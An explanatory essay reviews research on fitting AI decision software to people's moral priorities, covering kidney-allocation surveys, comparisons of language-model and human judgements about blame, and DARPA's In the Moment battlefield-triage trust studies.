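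The scores only break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution of that size with the highest total score. If it maximized the total score alone, one patient with the top score would outweigh nine patients like Ben. Freedman and colleagues never asked anyone about such a tradeoff, and it can't be decided from the scores, because they reflect how many people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly.

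Breaking ties can still greatly affect who gets matched. In simulations of five years of matching, both the old and the new software matched about 62% of pairs. The old software gave all eight types of patient roughly the same chance of a match, while the new software matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. The order of the scores mattered more than their exact values. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, the results hardly changed.

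Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were online workers, who may not represent the public, and the researchers did not tell them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

### Rules that a weighted sum can't express

With only eight possible patients, each can have a separate score. Eight traits with four values each would make 65,536 possible patients, far too many to compare. Researchers therefore usually assume that a patient's score is a weighted sum, such as:

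score = w₁ × (years of life gained) + w₂ × (number of dependants) + …

To find out whether people think this way, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee designing allocation rules, and explained their choices between pairs of patients. Ten of the 20 used cut-offs or similar rules. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

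A weighted sum can't represent the first of these rules. Suppose a woman who follows it chooses between a patient with one dependant who would gain 10 years and a patient with none who would gain 15. She picks the first, so one dependant must carry more weight than five years of life. She then chooses between a patient with two dependants who would gain 10 years and a patient with one who would gain 11. Both have dependants, so she picks the second, who would gain an extra year. This requires one dependant to carry less weight than one year. No weights fit both choices, even though her rule is clear.

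Other participants ranked the traits and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first. Some thought dependants mattered only if they were young. People also had different reasons for considering the same trait. Some counted past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold the patient accountable. These two groups would disagree about someone who had given up drinking for good, but a single weight on past drinking would not distinguish between their views.

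Weighted sums may still predict most choices well. Many participants said that adding up weighted priorities came closest to how they decided, though they couldn't give exact weights. But the errors are systematic. A model that misses the woman's cut-off will get her priorities wrong in the same way whenever two patients with dependants compete. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) partly corrects this with models that learn how each person simplifies the facts before combining them. These models predicted people's kidney choices with high accuracy.

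### When people change their answers

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds while explaining their views. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in a larger group. They invited people to five online sessions, up to three days apart. Each session had 60 choices between two kidney patients described by eight traits. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the traits and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

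When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the traits favoured one patient, and more often when some traits favoured one patient and some the other. People who took more traits into account also changed their answers more often.

The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how far the models agreed. They divided people at the median on both measures of consistency:

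| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important traits |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also moved to fewer traits |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many traits, with little change in priorities |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept changing how much each trait counted |

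Someone who is tired of reading about eight traits may start looking only at the one she cares about most, and an allocation policy shouldn't reflect that error. But someone who has never thought about kidney allocation may need fifty choices to work out what she believes, and then her simpler later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues point out that either explanation could account for the narrowing in the first two groups. People in the last group may have been answering carelessly, or may not yet have formed a settled view.

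The order of a person's answers can help explain why they are inconsistent. If someone sees the same question ten times and chooses patient A the first four times and patient B the last six, she has probably changed her mind. If she switches between them in no clear order, she is more likely to be guessing or torn. But someone who gets bored halfway through can also produce the first pattern, so researchers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

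Why people's answers change determines what a developer should do. If they reconsidered and changed their minds, the model should follow their later answers. If the changes are noise, it should use all the answers and give no single answer much weight. Getting this wrong affects some people more than others. Models trained on one person's choices were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one, and they tended to get worse over time for the least consistent group.

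These models still predicted people's choices better than a single language model trained on everyone's answers. Software can copy one chosen expert, as researchers have tried for battlefield triage, but a national kidney list needs one set of priorities for everyone. The study may understate the problem, because about 1,000 of the 1,410 people who began it are missing from the analysis, and those who stayed may have been more careful. It also covered only about two weeks, while an allocation policy can last for years.

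### People who would rather flip a coin

Most surveys make people choose one of two patients, which hides indecision. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) asked 60 people 15 kidney questions and required them to choose a patient. Another 62 people answered the same questions but could also say that a coin flip should decide. The votes of undecided people did not always split evenly once they had to choose, which suggests that they were not always simply indifferent.

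The difference can change which patient wins. Suppose four people choose patient X, five choose patient Y and seven are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each patient, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. But if, when pressed, five of the seven lean towards X and two towards Y, X wins by 9 to 7.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates two reasons for indecision, indifference and conflict. An indifferent person doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney, so widespread indifference would leave policymakers free to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity. A conflicted person minds a great deal but sees strong reasons on both sides. Widespread conflict would be a sign that the choice is morally difficult and that some people will consider either answer wrong. Six of the 20 interviewees were unsure of their judgements, and one said of a choice,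 "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* that asking people to compare two patients confuses means with ends. They think people should instead say what they want an allocation system to achieve, and a computer should work out which rules achieve it. Freedman's survey illustrates the problem, because respondents couldn't have known that their answers would mainly affect patients who are hard to match.

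Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare heart transplant systems by their overall results. In one example, one system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the other, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities. Each person answered about 40 such questions. The weights calculated from their answers averaged 37% for years of life gained, 28% for survival on the waiting list, and about 10% each for transplant rates among poorer patients and among patients who are biologically hard to match.

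A weighted sum correctly predicted about 76% of people's answers to ten further questions, and 80% when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". For the 13 people who had also explained their choices in writing, it predicted 82% of answers correctly, compared with at most 79% for language models given the explanations. Cut-offs may matter less here because the questions concern thousands of patients at once.

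The researchers then designed a policy around the average weights and simulated it with US data from 2019. It achieved 95% of the best possible value, compared with 66% for the current policy. This comparison favours the new policy because it scores both policies by the weights the new one was designed to satisfy. Even so, the new policy gained 10.1 years of life per heart instead of 4.5 and gave poorer patients more transplants, but it moved hearts 121 miles further on average. Since 26 academics don't represent the public, the study mainly shows that the method can work.

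### Language models asked the same questions

Instead of surveying the public, a hospital could ask a language model which patient should come first. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with those of nine models released in 2024 and 2025. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer of them.

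The models also weighed the traits differently from people. On Freedman's 28 pairs, people usually put age before drinking, but they would still choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other traits, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In harder cases that divided people, most models often chose the patient the majority had rejected.

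The models' answers showed little of the disagreement found among people. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers went against its own usual choice. Offering a coin flip made little difference because the models rarely chose it. They chose it no more often when the option said that both patients deserved the kidney or were too similar to choose between. A doctor who asked one of these models about a case that divides the public would probably get a firm answer that didn't mention the disagreement.

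The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They had 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They trained four open models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted a person's decision.

| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin flip allowed, before | Coin flip allowed, after |
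|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but a decision tree, which is a simple set of if-then rules, did about as well as the best language model and is much easier to inspect. No system that gives everyone the same answer could get close to 100%, because people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

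Before fine-tuning, none of these four models ever chose the coin flip. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

### Blaming a patient and denying a kidney

Newer models can answer much more like humans on one moral question and much less like them on the next. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven could answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, which made 19 configurations. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

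In every case, patients A and B both need a kidney, and B has a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking. One set of questions was about how responsible B was. A second set was about who should get the kidney, given that B had stopped, was unlikely to relapse and could expect to live as long as A. B's habit therefore no longer affected how much good the kidney would do.

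| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the habit? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the illness? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for not getting the transplant? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's habit? (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Is it B's own fault not to get the kidney? (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Share who would decide by lot | 29% | 83% |

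Models and people agreed almost exactly that B was responsible for smoking, which is easy to agree on because nearly everybody thinks this of smokers. But about 68% of people gave the kidney to A, while most models chose to draw lots. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to the human pattern but chose B in about a fifth of cases, compared with 3% of people.

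Switching on reasoning did not close the gap in the seven models that allow both settings. It raised their ratings of B's responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.56 points, but the share of decisions by lot also rose, from 82% to 88%. Hosseini and colleagues also read what five models wrote before deciding. When these models rated B highly responsible but still chose a lottery, 97% of their answers acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. The researchers conclude that the models follow a stable principle of equal treatment. That fits the high ratings for unfairness, but the written reasons may not be the true ones, and the researchers identified them mainly by keywords.

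The setting explains part of the result. The share of decisions made by lot fell from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation. It also matters that blame was the only difference between the patients. The older models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* hardly ever flipped a coin, probably because the patients in that study differed in age, drinking or dependants, which gave the models other reasons to choose.

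What B could have known also affected the models' ratings far more than people's. On the seven-point scale, the models rated B's responsibility for the illness at 5.07 if B had known the risk and 2.08 if B had no easy way of finding out. People's ratings differed by only about 0.4 points. If B had been wrongly told that the habit was safe, the models rated B's responsibility almost as low as when B had no easy way of finding out, even if the bad advice came from an AI.

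### Whose judgement should an AI follow?

Whether the lottery is a fault in the models depends on whose judgement they should match. One answer is the majority's. The public donates the organs and may one day need them, and experts have no special authority on how much blame should count. Freedman and colleagues note that committees often set the weights in kidney exchanges in ways that outsiders can hardly follow. Nobody has given a company the authority to train a model to overrule two thirds of the public on a moral question.

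But there are reasons to doubt the majority's choice in this case. People rated its unfairness 3.9 on average, where 4 is neutral, so as a group they were unsure whether the choice most of them had made was fair. They might also answer differently if asked again a week later. And a majority can be unjust. Few people would accept a racial preference because two thirds of survey respondents shared it, and Freedman's method already limits the majority by leaving out traits that most people reject on reflection.

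Professional ethics supports a different approach, which is close to what most of the models did. Doctors need patients to be honest about drinking and drugs, and patients will lie if the truth can keep them from getting a kidney. Doctors also rarely have the facts they need to judge blame fairly, such as whether the patient was addicted or knew the risk. Hosseini and colleagues cite frameworks for allocating scarce treatment that emphasise the greatest benefit, equal treatment and priority for the worst off. If two patients would benefit equally and are equally ill, these principles support a lottery.

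Ethical principles give less guidance when patients differ, because the principles then conflict. With donor livers, for example, treating the most urgent patients first can conflict with achieving the greatest total benefit. A survey cited in an interview study by Keswani and colleagues found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. Someone would therefore still have to decide which professionals' views an AI should follow if it were designed to follow "professional ethics".

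The third option is to follow the allocation policy already in force. The same rules then apply to everyone on the list, and patients can read and challenge them. If each hospital instead followed its own model's moral priorities, B's chance of a kidney would depend on which model the hospital had bought, ranging from almost zero with Llama 4 Scout to one half with a model that always draws lots. Existing policy can also include the public's views. The US lung policy already uses weights based on a survey of priorities, and officials are considering the same approach for hearts, according to Zilberstein and colleagues.

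An official policy can still be wrong, as the old kidney formula was when it kept black patients off the transplant list. Including the public's views through surveys doesn't remove this risk. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such surveys. For example, a transplant centre with many urgent patients could overstate how much it thinks urgency should count.

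Existing policy is the best basis for a decision about a particular patient, because neither a doctor nor a software company should change the rules for one person. Under that policy, whether patients are to blame for their illness would rarely matter, since real patients nearly always differ in waiting time or urgency. According to Freedman and colleagues, drinking after diagnosis already disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. That rule can be defended by the risk to the new kidney, without punishing anyone for the past. If two patients are tied and have the same prospects, an AI should recommend a lottery unless the policy says otherwise.

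The public's views matter most when officials write the policy, and a quick survey is a poor way to collect them. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to agree. Participants could hear from a transplant patient who used to drink and a doctor who treats addiction before deciding whether past habits should count. If two thirds still favoured patient A, officials would have a much stronger reason to change the rule. Nobody has tested whether people's answers about kidneys would be more stable after these discussions than when they choose alone at a screen.

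## Battlefield triage: matching software to one medic's priorities

Unlike a national kidney list, software that makes decisions for a single army medic could follow that medic's own moral priorities. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is testing this idea in a programme called In the Moment. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once.

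DARPA hypothesizes that people will be more willing to hand difficult decisions to software that matches their priorities. Experiments modestly support this, but they have measured only medics' trust in the software and not the quality of its decisions about patients.

### Decisions without a right answer

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), concerns decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts often disagree. Developers usually test software by comparing its answers with correct ones, which is impossible here. DARPA therefore wants to base trust, which it defines as a person's willingness to delegate, on how closely the software resembles a trusted person. Its goal is "human-off-the-loop" software, which decides without a person checking each case.

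In the Moment aims for software that adapts to each user. The alternative is to fix the priorities in advance. DARPA gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers choose how to value different risks without involving the people who will use the cars.

Researchers call the priorities they measure "attributes". McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by the programme's evaluation team, tested four:

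- **merit focus**, how far a medic favours patients who are not to blame for the situation;
- **affiliation focus**, how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit;
- **personal safety**, how much weight a medic gives to avoiding danger during triage;
- **search or stay**, whether a medic tends to look for more casualties or keep treating the current one.

Other studies in the programme measured how much a medic cares about the number of lives saved or the survivors' quality of life. There is no agreed list of such attributes, and DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the search for ones that predict trust as a task for further research.

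### Measuring a medic and comparing the software

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe one way to measure these attributes. Participants play a combat medic in a series of short scenarios. In one, they see two casualties and choose among five courses of action. The researchers score each choice on an attribute, such as saving the most lives, and use the scores to estimate how often the person leans each way. They do the same for the software, then compare the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

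D = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the software's, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only two kinds of choice, and a medic makes the one that saves more lives in 80% of cases. Software that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and software that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

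The medic and the software can disagree even when the divergence is 0. If each chooses to save more lives in 80 cases out of 100, they could still disagree in as many as 40, because their 20 exceptions may be different cases.

The measurements also need a lot of data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 choices per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 for each attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next, and filled in the rest with statistical smoothing.

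### Steering a language model

The simplest way to give a language model a medic's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 62 triage scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each option as high or low on one of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient.

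The researchers then had the model answer each question ten times, five with instructions to be high on the attribute and five with instructions to be low. For a high target, they counted each of the first five answers as a vote for the option it chose and each of the other five as a vote against the option it chose. With the best model, Llama 2 13B, the share of answers that matched a high target rose from 49% without steering to 80% with a single instruction and 83% with voting. For low targets, it rose from 51% to 76% and then 86%. The models are from 2023 and some attributes had very few scenarios (following protocol had only three), so the results are mainly evidence that steering is possible.

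In a later method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model uses examples as a guide to score every option on every attribute, and gives reasons for its scores. A formula, rather than the model, then picks the option whose scores are closest to the user's profile. This makes the system easier to inspect, because a reader can see the scores and check how they led to the choice. The same scores can also be reused for any user.

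### The robber and the shop clerk

In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, two profiles can lead to different choices of patient. An ambulance worker has just loaded a man with a gunshot wound when the police say he is an armed robber who shot a shop clerk. The clerk is still inside the shop, just as badly hurt, and the ambulance has room for only one patient.

The table applies the later method with invented scores between 0 and 1. Medic A's profile is 0.8 for continuing care and 0.3 for merit, and Medic B's is the reverse.

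| Option | Continuing care | Merit | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the robber | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Unload him and take the clerk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The distance between medic A and the first option is √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.3)²) = 0.14. The software chooses the robber for medic A and the clerk for medic B.

A third medic who scores 0.5 on both attributes is 0.50 from the first option and 0.57 from the second, so the software picks the robber. But if the test had put her merit focus at 0.6, the second option would be closer and the clerk would go to hospital. A profile based on a dozen choices could easily be off by 0.1. People also change their answers, as they did when they were asked repeated questions about kidney patients.

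### Do people trust software that shares their priorities?

The programme's largest published experiment used people with no medical training. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 civilians make triage choices and then rate their trust in a simulated decision maker that made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when it made the same choice. The paper concludes that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but its statistical test found no clear evidence of this.

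In the first test with professionals, Cohn and colleagues studied 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, and found no significant link between alignment and trust. For the next study, they gave participants clearer information about the severity of injuries and adjusted the software. Alignment then predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for the priority on saving lives, but not clearly for quality of life. A new way of scoring the same data produced a link for both priorities. That result needs a fresh test, because the researchers developed the new scoring after seeing that the old one had failed.

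In May 2025, Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented another early test, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at an engineering conference. That October, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* reported that this alignment was linked to both trust in AI systems and delegation to them.

The most relevant figures come from McVay and colleagues, who studied 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. They measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by software that was close to their profile, far from it, or not steered at all. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

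The result for delegation looks much stronger, but it measures which software medics prefer, not how many would delegate to it. Participants had to choose between the aligned software and the unsteered version, and they preferred the aligned one in 85% of choices. A one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of that preference by 2.75. Even a medic who would never let software decide had to pick one of the two.

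### The UK trials

British military medics took part in related trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that researchers measured how participants prioritised merit, affiliation, quality of life and the amount of life saved. Participants responded first to desktop scenarios and then to simulated mass casualties in virtual reality.

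An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed its responses and decided whether they trusted this "medic" enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterward that it was an AI. Cohn and colleagues had also kept participants from knowing whether they were rating a person or software.

Hiding the AI is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because people's opinions about AI can't influence their ratings. But it leaves out part of what DARPA wants to know. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI. A medic who trusts an anonymous colleague might refuse the same advice from a computer. Researchers could measure the difference by telling half of the participants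 beforehand that an AI is involved.

Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, and no results appear to have been published since.

The American team used virtual reality to check whether answers on a screen predict behaviour in a more realistic setting. McVay and colleagues report that participants' profiles predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated, but give no effect sizes. If the UK results include effect sizes, those would show how well a desktop test predicts what a medic does under pressure.

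### From triage to cyber defence

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and added defence against cyberattacks, where people must weigh keeping data secret against keeping a system running. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says the target for how often people prefer aligned software to an unsteered version rose from 60% to 85%. McVay and colleagues' result matches the new target exactly.

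DARPA is still funding research to test the basic idea. In August 2025, it asked small businesses, in a call for proposals (*SBIR*), to validate the hypothesis that attributes are "identifiable and measurable" and meaningfully linked to people's decisions. This is sensible to check, but software needs a reliable measure of a medic's priorities before it can copy them.

### Trusted software can still decide badly

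DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The experiments address only whether people are willing to trust it. Even when experts disagree about whom to treat first, much of triage has right and wrong answers, such as whether a wound is still bleeding. Software could match a medic's priority of saving the most lives and still be wrong about who can survive.

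Suppose 80 of 100 triage decisions have a medically correct answer and 20 depend on priorities. System X agrees with the medic on 18 of the 20 but gets 64 of the 80 right. System Y agrees on 10 of the 20 and gets 76 of the 80 right. A medic who sees only the 20 decisions will probably choose X, although Y makes 12 fewer medical mistakes.

DARPA's researchers could reply that they take competence for granted and are studying what else trust requires. Turek (2024), a DARPA official, explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme focuses on human characteristics, whereas others look at error rates. But a medic has to consider both. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on an AI's values, its accuracy and the actions open to it, and that trusting it with whatever problem comes up would require almost perfect alignment.

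Other research also suggests that trust is a poor guide to quality. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study outside medicine, people's trust in delegating to AI was related to how they felt about the work but not to the graded quality of the result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 medical studies, found that explanations can make clinicians trust an AI's wrong advice too much. Shared priorities might have the same effect, since people may check a decision less carefully if they would have made it themselves.

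Researchers could test part of this without risking patients. Kitware already uses a physiology simulator to create casualties for the scenarios. The same kind of simulation could estimate how many casualties would survive under each system's decisions, and medics with different priorities could judge whether the remaining choices were defensible.

### The medic's faults and the patient's wishes

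The best argument for copying a medic is that somebody's priorities will decide these cases anyway. A casualty's treatment already depends on which medic arrives. Software that follows the same medic's priorities adds little arbitrariness, and the medic can explain and defend them. Respondents in the survey on AI reasoning also wanted human-like reasoning for allocating scarce medical resources.

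Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners and help them treat more people faster. This differs from the idea in the experiments. A novice who needs an expert's judgement gains little from software that copies their own, but may not trust software that copies an expert with different priorities.

Software that copies a person's priorities also copies that person's faults. For low fairness, Hu and colleagues told the model to favour patients of high social status and wrote that its reasoning "should reflect your prejudices". They were testing how far steering can go, not recommending these priorities, but the test shows that the method works for bad priorities as well as good ones. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), an unsteered model first treated a thief because he had the more serious injuries. When the researchers steered it to reward moral merit,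 it first treated the person who had tried to stop the thief.

Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who would favour a comrade over a more badly injured enemy should not get software that does the same, however much the medic would trust it. Such software could also harm more people than one biased medic could, because an army could copy the same profile to many units.

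The patient has more at stake than the medic but has no say in the profile. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study, notes that research on trust in healthcare often overlooks patients. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an AI agent that would speak for a patient in planning future care. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates as a possible use of their methods.

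Soldiers could help write the triage rules before anyone is hurt, since an unconscious soldier can't state any wishes and two casualties who both want to be treated first can't both be. An army could let medics set their own preference for searching or staying, where experienced people reasonably differ, but bar the software from considering merit or unit. This might make medics trust the software a little less, but it would give a wounded prisoner more reason to trust it.
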